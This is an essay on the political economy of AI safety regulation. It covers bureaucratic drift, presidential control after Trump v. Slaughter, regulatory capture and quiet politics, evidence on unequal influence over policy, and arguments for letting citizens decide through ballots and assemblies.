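Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what lawmakers wanted a law to do and how the agency carries it out. Suppose Congress passes an AI safety law that is meant to yield a strictness of 4. The House of Representatives prefers 3, the Senate 4 and the president 6, and all three must agree to pass a new law. The agency prefers 8.

If the agency sets policy at 8, the House, the Senate and the president will all want a less strict law, and they will pass one. The same is true at 6.5, since even the president would rather have 6. But if the agency chooses 6, the president has no reason to sign anything less strict. The House and Senate can hold hearings and pass a bill that restores 4, but the president will veto it, and policy will stay at 6 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the veto.

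This drift wipes out what the House gained from the law. The House's ideal policy is 3, which is as far from 6 as from 0, where policy would be without the law. If House members expect this drift, they have no reason to vote for the law unless it includes some control over the agency.

The threat of a new law still helps the Senate. Without it, this agency would leave the Senate with a loss of 16, compared with 9 under the fixed rule. The threat keeps the agency from going beyond 6, which limits the loss to 4. Delegating to an agency with extreme views can therefore make sense if legislators can see what it does and agree on roughly what they want.

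Congress can reduce the drift further with tools such as a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it.

| Tool | Strictness in the example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 5, if the new director prefers 5 | The president, who prefers 6, is willing to nominate her |
| Budgets | 4, if Congress forbids spending on anything stricter | The president believes Congress would otherwise leave the agency without money |
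| Reporting duties | 6, down from 8 if nobody had noticed the drift | The reports are accurate and someone reads them |
| Sunset clause | 4, if Congress offers to renew the law at that level | The president prefers 4 to having no law |
| Veto of rules by a single chamber | 4 | The drift comes from a new rule |

The budget threat is weaker than it looks. An agency with no money would enforce nothing, which puts policy at 0, and the Senate prefers 6 to 0. If the president vetoes the spending restriction and waits, the senators may give in and fund the agency without the restriction. A sunset clause creates a similar standoff. Everyone prefers 4 to no law, but they could end up with no law if each side waits for the other to give in.

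A reporting duty doesn't give legislators new power to change policy. It moves the agency's policy from 8 to 6 only because the president and Congress would act if they knew the policy was at 8. If it is already at 6, the House and Senate will get an accurate report on a policy they dislike and can't change.

Legislatures differ greatly in their power to veto agency rules. The US Supreme Court struck down the single-chamber veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, both chambers can vote to cancel a new rule, but the president can veto their resolution, so in the example, policy would stay at 6. The European Parliament's power to block changes to the AI Act's computation threshold is much closer to the veto that Congress lost. A veto doesn't help when policy drifts because the agency does nothing. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation,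 an unchanged threshold covers fewer of those models, and the Parliament has no new rule to block.

### Control through the president

In the drift example, the president protects an agency that has departed from what Congress wanted. Some lawyers and political scientists think the president should have the final say anyway, because a single elected person is easier to hold responsible than a committee or a board of experts. Elena Kagan, then a law professor, argued influentially for presidential direction of agencies in *Presidential Administration* (2001), though she accepted that Congress could make some agencies independent.

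The U.S. Supreme Court went much further in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that this protection violated the Constitution. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

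Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to voters for what they do. He also denied that insulating agencies from the president produces neutral government by experts, arguing that it often just makes them more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Kagan, by then a justice, joined Sotomayor's dissent.

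The ruling would probably prevent Congress from creating the insulated AI regulator that Tucker's conditions describe. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists powers that the Court treats as executive, including issuing binding regulations for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An agency that could block a frontier model would very likely be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its leaders at will. The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of what the Court called its distinct historical tradition, which a new AI agency would lack.

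A body that only tested models and published the results might be treated differently, though the Court did not define the limits of executive power. Congress could also place the evaluators in the legislative branch. HR Dive quotes Roberts as saying that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, as long as it doesn't "foist" them on the president. An evaluation office that reported to Congress could provide the insulated evaluators that Maskin and Tirole suggest.

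Suppose the next president in the drift example prefers 1, and Congress and the law stay the same. An insulated agency that prefers 8 would have to move from 6 to 4, because the president and both chambers would now want something less strict than 6, and the Senate won't accept less than 4. An agency whose director the president can dismiss would move to 1, and the president would veto any bill to raise it. Supporters of presidential control can say that voters chose this president and can remove him, but voters chose him on many issues at once. The legislators who voted for a law meant to yield 4 could also fairly complain.

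Congress may struggle to take the power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, expects presidents to veto bills that reduce their regulatory power, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. He and the dissenters also suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without protection from dismissal. The delegation rule supports this suggestion. Legislators who accepted a small bias when they wrote the law may now face a much larger one, and they can't easily repeal the law.

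Congress still has some tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can impose procedures, make senior appointments subject to the Senate's consent, or break up an agency. It can also forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members present, or require more than a bare majority for decisions, so that at least one member from the other party has to agree. But the president can now dismiss the members from the other party, and if too few were left to act, the commission would stop working. That would restrain an agency that was too strict, but it wouldn't help legislators who fear that the president will enforce too little.

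An earlier decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), gave more control to judges. For 40 years courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. They must now decide for themselves what the law means, although they still defer to agencies on facts and where Congress has clearly given an agency discretion. In the drift example, a court that read the law as Congress intended could move policy from 6 back to 4 without the president's signature. But Congress would have to state its intentions clearly in the law, and that is difficult with AI. At oral argument, Justice Kagan used AI as her example of a subject on which Congress could hardly see a week ahead.

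*Loper Bright* constrains regulators by making it harder for an agency to apply an old law to a new danger. *Slaughter* constrains them only when they disagree with the president, though Accounting Today places it in a line of decisions that constrain regulators. A president who wanted strict AI rules could now get them from a commission that would once have resisted him.

### When control at a distance fails

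Disagreement among elected politicians gives an agency more freedom. If the president in the original example preferred 9 instead of 6, the agency could set policy at 8 and keep it there, because he would veto anything less strict. If everyone preferred 4, the agency couldn't move policy away from 4. AI safety policy divides politicians within parties as well as between them, so the range of views could be wide.

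Politicians who agree may still oversee an agency too little, because each would rather leave the work to the others (Gailmard 2002). Suppose auditing an AI agency takes 8 units of effort, and the audit is worth 6 units to each of two committees. The audit is worth 12 units in total, but neither committee will do it alone. Gailmard finds that this problem becomes more likely as oversight becomes more important and more effective. Giving several committees better tools for auditing AI agencies could therefore disappoint unless one committee is responsible for the audits.

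Legislators also need some expertise, though less than the agency has, to tell a serious complaint from a self-serving one and write a law that corrects the problem. Gailmard notes that a legislature can acquire its own expertise and then delegate less, but members have little electoral reason to make the effort. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) recalls Morris Fiorina's argument from the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and wins few votes. Fire alarms were supposed to solve this problem by bringing complaints to members who could gain from answering them. Hall and Miler point out that a member still has to decide to intervene when a complaint arrives, and that political scientists knew much less about those decisions than about the procedures.

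Fire alarms also depend on someone being able to notice the problem. A developer knows when an agency has delayed its model, but the people put at risk by a lax test don't know that it was lax, and may not know that there was a test. When the threshold is classified, as it is in the US, even an outside expert can't tell whether officials wrongly left out a model. An AI company's employees might know, but they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

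This makes the complaints that do arrive misleading. Suppose an agency is too strict ten times and too lax ten times. Developers report nine of the overly strict decisions, and outsiders discover one of the overly lax ones. Legislators hear nine complaints about strictness and one about laxity, and may reasonably conclude that the agency is too strict. If they respond by cutting its budget or appointing a more lenient director, the agency's staff will learn that strict decisions cause trouble much more often than lax ones, even though nobody at the agency or in Congress set out to favour the developers.

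## The case that low attention hands policy to organised interests

Developers complain about strict rules more often than the public complains about lax ones, partly because each developer has more to gain from complaining. Since the 1960s, several political scientists and economists have argued that such differences affect what governments decide, especially when few people follow the issue.

### Who joins the fight

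In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a fight watched by a crowd. The crowd so outnumbers the fighters that the result usually depends on whether it joins in. The winning side therefore wants to keep the fight private, while the losing side wants to draw in bystanders. Likewise, a developer that is getting its way with a few officials over a testing threshold has good reason to keep the matter in a technical working group.

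Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to organise even when their members would gain from it. Suppose a weaker testing rule would save three developers $20 million each and expose 100 million people to a risk that each would pay $2 to avoid. The public would lose $200 million and the developers would gain $60 million. If a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, any one of the developers would pay for it alone. A citizen who contributes her $2 has almost no effect on the result, and she benefits from a strict rule whether or not she contributes, so she keeps her money. A rich donor could fund the public's side, but then the donor would decide what that side asks for.

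George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries obtain regulation from politicians in return for votes and money, and that it mostly works to the industry's benefit. A captured regulator may still be strict, so the strictness of a rule is a poor guide to whom it serves. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938, which suited the existing ones. A large AI developer might likewise welcome a licensing rule that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

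### Quiet politics

Industries do lose some fights, including expensive ones. Pepper Culpepper thinks public attention largely explains which ones they lose.

*Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Managers care intensely about these rules, while most voters never think about them. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. The rules differed between countries because the managers wanted different rules.

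According to Culpepper, few politicians master takeover law because doing so takes a long time and wins no votes if voters are indifferent. When they have to make a decision, they rely on people who already know the subject, many of whom run companies. Governments often leave the drafting to a committee that includes managers, who can influence which options anyone considers. Journalists also have little reason to learn the details, since their readers aren't interested, so they turn to business experts and tend to describe the dispute in those experts' terms. A politician who disagrees with the managers then has few other experts to consult and little press coverage to help her. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and this deference to their expertise, not to campaign donations.

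His Dutch case shows how a committee can help managers even if nobody follows its advice. Many Dutch companies could fend off a buyer by issuing special shares to a friendly trust office, which had to pay only a quarter of their nominal value up front. *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance* (de Jong, DeJong and colleagues, 2000) recounts how an association of listed companies and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange agreed in 1996 to set up a committee on how companies should be run. Jaap Peters, the retired head of the insurer Aegon, chaired it. Investors had seats, but unions did not.

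The Peters Committee made 40 recommendations in 1997 and relied on companies to adopt them voluntarily. De Jong and colleagues found no short-term change in how companies were run. Finance scholars treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper thinks it gave managers what they most wanted, which was to keep their takeover defences.

Later that year, the finance ministry proposed letting a court remove a company's takeover defences once a buyer had held 70% of it for a year, according to Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998). The Liberal Party, in government from 1994 to 2006, and the large investors' lobby both wanted reform. Culpepper's *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition* (2010) describes how the managers' lobby consistently defeated them.

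Some evidence fits this account less well. Eurofound reported that unions as well as employers had been fairly supportive of takeover defences, partly because the defences guarded against corporate raiders. Employees' councils usually sided with their own managers against a buyer. The managers may therefore have won with a policy that many workers also preferred. Fleckner and Hopt (2013), in *Corporate governance in the Netherlands*, also describe a "very public debate" about the defences in the early 1990s. Culpepper could still be right, because a debate can fill the financial pages without reaching most voters, but a measure of what voters were following would make his case stronger.

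### When the public notices

Culpepper expects business to lose influence as an issue becomes more salient. Morgan and Ibsen (2021) give a Swiss example in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers could earn even when their companies failed. Campaigners gathered 100,000 signatures for an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries, and 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013 despite business opposition.

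Attention doesn't always hurt companies, however. Swiss voters rejected a higher inheritance tax after businesses warned that it would drive away investment. German banks ran a noisy campaign against EU capital requirements, which limit how much banks can lend, and got them loosened. They had persuaded unions and other companies that the rules would reduce credit for smaller firms.

Culpepper reconsidered the argument a decade after his book, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). He thought populist attacks on experts and elites had made politicians less willing to defer to business. Business had also become more divided, and individual companies, above all the technology giants, were replacing associations as the main lobbyists. But quiet deals had survived, even under populist governments. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while keeping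 its arrangements with German car makers.

Culpepper was most worried about the news media. Voters can influence a government only if it thinks they are paying attention, and voters follow its actions mainly through the media. If people who use different outlets see entirely different stories, a government has less to fear from any one outlet's coverage.

Culpepper and Taeku Lee are more hopeful in their book *Billionaire Backlash*, which they discussed in Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). They argue that a corporate scandal can make a difficult subject simple and show angry people that many others are angry too. This helps overcome the problem Olson described, although someone still has to turn the anger into a law.

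In 2010, Senate investigators found emails in which employees of the investment bank Goldman Sachs disparaged a product they were selling to clients. Republicans had been blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform. They still disliked it, but they didn't want to be seen defending Goldman, and their resistance collapsed within days. The gains from a scandal can fade, though, and in 2018 politicians relaxed the law for more banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

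Campaigners sometimes make a victory last. Companies began trying to weaken California's privacy law soon after it passed in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had campaigned for it, responded with a 2020 ballot measure that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. About 56% of voters approved it.

Lee and Culpepper surveyed nearly 70,000 people and ran experiments in six countries. Participants who read real news stories about a scandal were generally more supportive of regulating corporations than those who didn't. Stories about individual victims mostly did not have a larger effect, although Lee had expected them to.

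Some scandals changed little. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, left-leaning American media tended to blame weak regulation while right-leaning media blamed its founder's morals, and their audiences divided the same way. News that the oil company Exxon had understood climate change in the 1970s increased support for climate regulation in Britain, France and Germany, but not among American Republicans. Lee accepts that scandals might have only a small effect on average. Scandals also come after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

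### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known general evidence on unequal influence comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions about proposed American policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

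In their model, going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised a policy's chance of adoption by about 76 percentage points. The same change among average citizens raised it by only 3 points, and the corresponding change among interest groups raised it by 56.

But affluent and middle-income people usually wanted the same thing. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times.

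That nearly even split understates the affluent's advantage, because most proposals fail and the middle was more often the group opposed. The government adopted 60 of the 185. If it had picked those 60 at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. Gilens also warned that a bias towards the status quo complicates such comparisons, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). Branham and colleagues found that the government adopted 37% of the proposals that only the affluent supported and 26% of those that only the middle supported, which suggests that the affluent had an advantage but nothing like complete control.

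When two groups agree so often, it is also hard to tell which one the government is following. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questioned whether Gilens and Page could tell influence from "democracy by coincidence", in which average citizens get what they want only because the affluent want it too. He found that their test could underestimate average citizens' influence by a wide margin, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, showed that even where the two groups' levels of support differed, policy was about the same as if officials had followed middle-income citizens and ignored the affluent. The proposals that middle-income citizens liked most were typically also the ones the affluent liked most.

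More recently, Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticised the practice of analysing only proposals on which income groups differ. He argues that it produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when researchers combine the parts. An invented example shows how this could happen:

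| Which group is keener | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share of proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Whether the poor or the affluent are keener on a policy, adoption rises by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20. When all four rows are combined, support among the poor seems irrelevant, because the average adoption rate is 30% at every level of their support. But officials who ignored the poor could produce the same table, since adoption also rises steadily with support among the affluent. Enns's criticism therefore makes it harder to claim that officials ignore poorer citizens, but a pattern like this can't prove that officials listen to them.

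The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a similar doubt with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?* (2026). Gelman wondered how much the political conclusion had changed, since Enns finds that proposals are more likely to pass when the affluent support them more than other groups do. Enns replied that politicians don't have such detailed information about group differences, so something else must explain the pattern. They agreed that the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile reveal little about the influence of the very rich.

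We can learn less about AI safety policy from this dispute than its prominence might suggest. Pollsters tend to ask about issues that are already salient, while Culpepper's argument is about issues that are not. The dispute is also mainly about income. Gilens and Page's finding on interest groups is more relevant to quiet politics, and these replies mostly do not address it.

### Who gets agencies to change their rules

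Studies of agency rules bear more directly on the decisions a specialist AI body would make. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules proposed by American federal agencies between 1994 and 2001, along with almost 1,700 public comments. The rules averaged roughly 50 comments each, so they were not famous controversies. The study compared what commenters wanted with how each rule changed before it was final. Agencies appeared to change rules to suit business commenters but not others.

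Companies may have had even more influence before the agencies published their proposals, which a study of comments can't detect. But businesses may simply have sent better comments. Suppose 60% of business comments and 20% of other comments contain useful data. An agency that responded only to useful data would act on business comments at three times the rate of others, without favouring business.

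### Capture and persuasion

A developer might show an AI agency that one of the agency's required tests doesn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If the agency then drops the test, the developer saves money and the public loses nothing. This is persuasion, because accurate information led officials to a better decision. It would be capture if the test worked and the agency dropped it to please the developer.

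Many cases probably fall in between. Officials may sincerely believe evidence that only the developers could afford to produce. Everything in a developer's submission may be true, yet the officials might have decided differently if someone had paid for the experiments the developer chose not to run. The deference to expertise that Culpepper describes can work this way without any corruption.

Low public attention also doesn't necessarily lead to policy that the public would reject. Few passengers follow the rules on aircraft maintenance, but airlines lose customers when planes crash, so passengers and airlines both have reason to want the rules to work. A company's interests overlap less with the public's when most of the harm would fall on people who aren't its customers, as it would if someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon.

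Rival organised interests can sometimes protect the public as well. Culpepper cites research by Scott James on British banking reform after the financial crisis. Once the large banks realised strict rules were coming, each concentrated on its own problems, and the government could play them off against one another. An AI developer that already has a good testing team might tell officials that a rule is workable when its rivals say it is not. But competitors have little reason to expose a weak rule that benefits all of them. Opposing interests can also make a deal at other people's expense. Morgan and Ibsen describe Danish unions and employers who negotiated quietly until the media and opponents within the unions drew attention to who would lose, and union members rejected some of the agreements.

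Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish capture from persuasion:

- **The source of an argument.** Researchers could show officials the same technical objection under a developer's name or a university's. If officials found it more convincing from the developer, even with all the data in front of them, then something besides the evidence was influencing them.
- **Whether the claims were true.** A developer might win an exemption by saying that a test takes eight months. If another laboratory did the test in three and the agency kept the exemption, it would need some other justification.
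- **The judgment of independent experts.** If experts with no ties to the industry saw the same information and consistently preferred a stricter rule, that would point towards capture, particularly if they gave the same weight as the agency to costs and safety.
- **Decisions that go against the industry.** An agency open to persuasion should tighten rules when the evidence gets worse as readily as it relaxes them when the evidence improves.
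- **The effect of publicity alone.** If an agency tightened a rule after a scandal that revealed nothing new about the danger, its earlier leniency probably didn't rest on the evidence. It might also be overreacting to public anger, so this is weaker evidence than the rest.

Job moves are harder to interpret. An official who later joins a developer may have been lenient to get the job, or the developer may have hired her because she knew the subject well. Researchers could compare her decisions with those of colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed in government, if the agency recorded who made each decision.

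## The case for letting citizens decide directly

Even an official free of industry influence has to decide how much danger the public should accept. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) that expert training doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision for everyone else. He used "guardianship" to mean rule by a small elite that claims superior knowledge and virtue, an idea he traced to Plato. He thought nuclear weapons offered about the strongest case for guardianship, because few subjects are as complex and none has greater potential consequences.

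### Experts as guardians

Dahl thought that decisions about nuclear weapons depended on moral questions, even though they looked technical. In the lecture *Las armas nucleares* (1985), he asks how large a risk of war a government may run in order to deter one, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Planners know more than other people about missiles, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better judges of these questions, and he suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

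He compares two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill almost every American. The second makes war much more likely, but a war would kill only about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 50% under the second, expected deaths are about 10% and 12.5% of the population. The first looks slightly better, but it carries a one-in-ten chance that almost nobody survives. An expert could supply these numbers and still be unable to say which strategy is right. An AI agency makes a similar choice when it divides its staff between testing for common cyberattacks and testing for the small chance of an engineered pandemic.

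A defender of guardianship can reply that today's planners are poor guardians, and that governments could train better ones in ethics as well as engineering and choose them for their public spirit. Dahl answers that specialists necessarily neglect other fields, and that no discipline combines the moral and technical knowledge that policy requires. He suggests asking anyone who claims to have both kinds of knowledge to propose policies in a dozen areas, then letting specialists in each area judge the proposals.

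He also thinks experts rely on untested assumptions about how the world works. When the US put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics correctly predicted from common sense that the Soviet Union would do the same. As late as 1982, the American air defence warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply.

A better answer from defenders of specialist agencies is that an AI agency isn't a form of guardianship. Dahl himself distinguishes delegated authority, which the public can take back, from the guardians' authority, which it could recover only by revolution. An AI agency's authority is delegated, because a legislature can abolish the agency. Much of Dahl's historical evidence also comes from dictatorships, so it is weak evidence about an agency that answers to ministers.

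But the power to take back authority is of little use if the public can't find out how officials use it. Dahl wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" for atomic energy policy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Secrecy remains a large part of the problem. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, only two nuclear states, France and the US, publish how many warheads they have. Voters are in much the same position with the American threshold for testing AI models, which is classified.

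Finally, Dahl argues that people become morally responsible by governing themselves, which includes learning from their mistakes. For example, voters who chose a poor hacking test could choose a better one next time. The argument is much weaker when a mistake leads to a catastrophe.

### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Citizens could settle the moral questions and leave the technical ones to experts. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a version of this in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012). He takes seriously Anthony Downs's point that a single vote is so unlikely to change an election that voters have no self-interested reason to study policy. Christiano therefore proposes that citizens choose society's aims, while legislators and experts look for the means.

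Ivanković explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015) that these aims include trade-offs between values, and that citizens mostly choose among packages of aims put together by parties and civil society groups. Christiano thinks this keeps citizens "in the driver's seat". To check on the experts, citizens rely on chains of people who each understand part of the subject. An evaluator can explain a hacking test to a policy analyst, who can explain its implications to a legislator or journalist, who can then explain them to voters.

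In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) proposes a similar division for AI, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts handle technical implementation. He would also let experts manage matters beyond public view, such as national security. That exception could cover a large part of AI safety policy.

The division is hard to apply to a danger threshold. Suppose a lax threshold covers 5 models a year and a strict one covers 20, and testing delays each model by a month. Voters who ask for "safety without needless delay" haven't chosen between them. Suppose they also say they would accept 10 months of total delay for each percentage point cut from the yearly chance of a serious attack. The strict threshold adds 15 months of delay, so by their standard it is justified if it cuts that chance by more than 1.5 points.

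One group of experts expects a cut of 3 points and another expects 0.5. If the agency takes the average, 1.75, it will choose the strict threshold. If it wants firm evidence before delaying a model, it will use the lower figure and choose the lax threshold. Although the voters have stated their aim very precisely, the agency still has to decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, which is partly a question of values.

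Voters could also tell the agency how cautious to be, but they would need to know the consequences. Someone who wanted the agency to use the most alarming estimate might change her mind after learning that this would delay a useful medical model by a year. People often work out what they want by seeing what they would have to give up. The division between aims and means therefore works better if experts can present several thresholds with their likely consequences and citizens can revise their aims in response. Elections are poorly suited to this exchange because they happen only every few years.

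The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that citizens could tell whether the experts had served their aims. In *Values-Only Voting* (2017), published on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who tells the captain where to go. The owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or Haiti. But if voters elect a party to reduce unemployment and unemployment doubles, they can't easily tell whether the party failed, because any other party might have done worse. Ivanković suggests agencies that track whether policies are achieving their aims, which could help Christiano's citizens. But these agencies, too, would learn little about AI safety from a year without incidents.

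Wording can also change which aims people choose. Dahl describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a flu outbreak expected to kill 600 people. Most participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. They reversed their choice when the researchers worded the same options differently, and sophisticated participants did so as often as naive ones. So a skilled question-writer could influence what the public seems to want from AI testing, but handing the choice to experts wouldn't remove the problem.

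### Separating one issue from the rest

Voters who know what they want may still not get it, because they elect politicians who decide many issues at once. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) analyses how this can defeat a majority on a single issue and how a separate ballot on that issue can help.

Suppose 100 voters choose between two parties. Seventy want strict testing of AI models but vote on economic policy. Another 20 oppose strict testing and also vote on economic policy. The remaining 10 oppose strict testing and vote only on that issue. The 90 economic voters divide evenly, so each party starts with 45 votes and needs support from the other 10 to win. If the parties take the same position on testing, those 10 divide evenly too.

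| Positions on testing | Votes for party A | Votes for party B |
|---|---|---|
| Both promise strict testing | 50 | 50 |
| A promises strict, B promises light | 45 | 55 |
| A promises light, B promises strict | 55 | 45 |
| Both promise light testing | 50 | 50 |

Each party gets more votes by promising light testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore promise it, and the 70 voters who want strict testing don't get it whichever party wins. On a separate ballot, strict testing would pass by 70 votes to 30.

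*Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* proves in its appendix that the parties may do this even if most of their own members want strict testing. Suppose party A's members value getting their economic policy at 10 units and strict testing at 6. Party B promises light testing. Because turnout is unpredictable, A has a 50% chance of winning if it also promises light testing and a 20% chance if it promises strict testing. Promising light testing gives A's members an expected 5 units, while promising strict testing gives them 3.2 (20% of 16). They would have to value strict testing at more than 15 units for the strict promise to be worth the risk.

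In the model, a single-minded minority can keep the majority from getting its way, and so can party members who choose the candidates and disagree with the majority about regulation, or an interest group that spends money to help candidates it likes. In each case, allowing ballot measures gives the majority a better chance, sometimes without a vote on a measure. If the majority is large enough that a measure would certainly pass, both parties may promise strict testing because voters would overturn light testing anyway.

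The result is less certain when the majority is smaller, and interest groups can also spend money on ballot campaigns. In the example, developers could defeat strict testing by 51 votes to 49 if their advertising won over 21 of the 70 people who support it.

Besley and Coate attach important caveats to their argument, and a policy that the majority agrees with is not necessarily good. A ballot doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If strict testing benefits each of the 70 by 1 unit, but harms each of the 20 opponents by 1 unit and each of the other 10 people by 10 units, the total gain is 70 and the total loss is 120. The 10 might be patients waiting for a treatment that a new model could help to find, or investors in the model. The 70 might also underestimate how much a catastrophe would harm them.

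A ballot also leaves out people in other countries. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people who have no vote there. A dangerous AI model could also affect people outside the country that regulates it. National legislatures leave these people out too, so their exclusion is a stronger reason for international rules than for preferring politicians to voters.

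The more practical difficulty is that most ballots offer only yes or no. Voters can approve strict testing, but somebody still has to write the question and choose the threshold.

### Assemblies drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly gives a small group the time to do that work. Organisers choose members of the public by lot, pay attention to whether the group resembles the population, and ask it to hear evidence and make recommendations. *The Prospects & Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (Fishkin and Mansbridge, 2017) describes several versions. In James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, a random sample of citizens usually meets for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing papers, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers survey participants at recruitment and again at the end.

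Fishkin hopes to learn what the whole population would think if everyone could consider an issue under good conditions. Participants could ask one group of experts why it expects a strict threshold to achieve a cut of 3 points, and the other why it expects only 0.5. They could then reconsider how much delay they would accept. They also have more reason than ordinary voters to make the effort, since each has one vote in, say, 150 instead of one in 50 million.

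An assembly of 150 people is large enough to reflect a clear majority. If 70% of the population favours strict testing, a random sample of that size will almost never have a majority opposed. If only 52% favour it, a majority of the sample will oppose it about 28% of the time, before anyone has heard any evidence. An assembly that splits 78 to 72 is therefore weak evidence of what the public would decide.

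Hélène Landemore makes a more ambitious case in Fishkin and Mansbridge's collection. She takes five criteria for democracy from Dahl's later work and argues that elected government fails three of them, because it doesn't ensure that citizens participate effectively, understand the issues or control the agenda. Elections also favour people with money or connections, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of becoming a representative. Her alternative, "open democracy", would combine assemblies with citizens' initiatives and online lawmaking. Control of the agenda could matter a great deal for AI safety, because citizens could raise a danger that neither officials nor developers wanted to discuss.

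An assembly can have more or less power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, set out levels of democratic decision-making for AI companies and regulators:

- At the lowest level above none, an assembly advises, and the regulator interprets its advice as it likes.
- At the next, the assembly writes a rule that takes effect unless the regulator vetoes or amends it under a procedure fixed beforehand.
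- Above that, the assembly's rule is binding if it is feasible and within the question the assembly received.
- A regulator can also commit itself to holding an assembly whenever a certain event occurs, so that it can't avoid one when the subject is awkward.
- At the highest level, citizens also help to decide when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving an assembly binding power if its members are poorly informed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate it. An assembly on AI would be particularly vulnerable when choosing witnesses, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for their developers. Letting rival groups nominate experts would help, though rivals can overlook the same problems.

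Members may not influence each other equally either. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argue that more advantaged participants can dominate a discussion. Alice Siu found that this happened less in Deliberative Polls than critics expected, but Fishkin and Mansbridge note that nobody has systematically compared how different formats affect it.

### What the sceptics say about voters

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought democracy was a competition among leaders for votes. He argued that politicians use the same techniques as advertisers, so what looks like the will of the people is largely a "manufactured will". If he was right, the result of a ballot on AI testing might reflect only which side campaigned better.

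Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), attack the "folk theory" of democracy, in which voters have policy preferences and elect leaders to carry them out. They argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or group, and often then adopt their party's positions. Voters also punish governments for events that governments can't control, such as droughts. If they are right, the 70 supporters of strict testing in the earlier example might change their minds as soon as their party's leader did.

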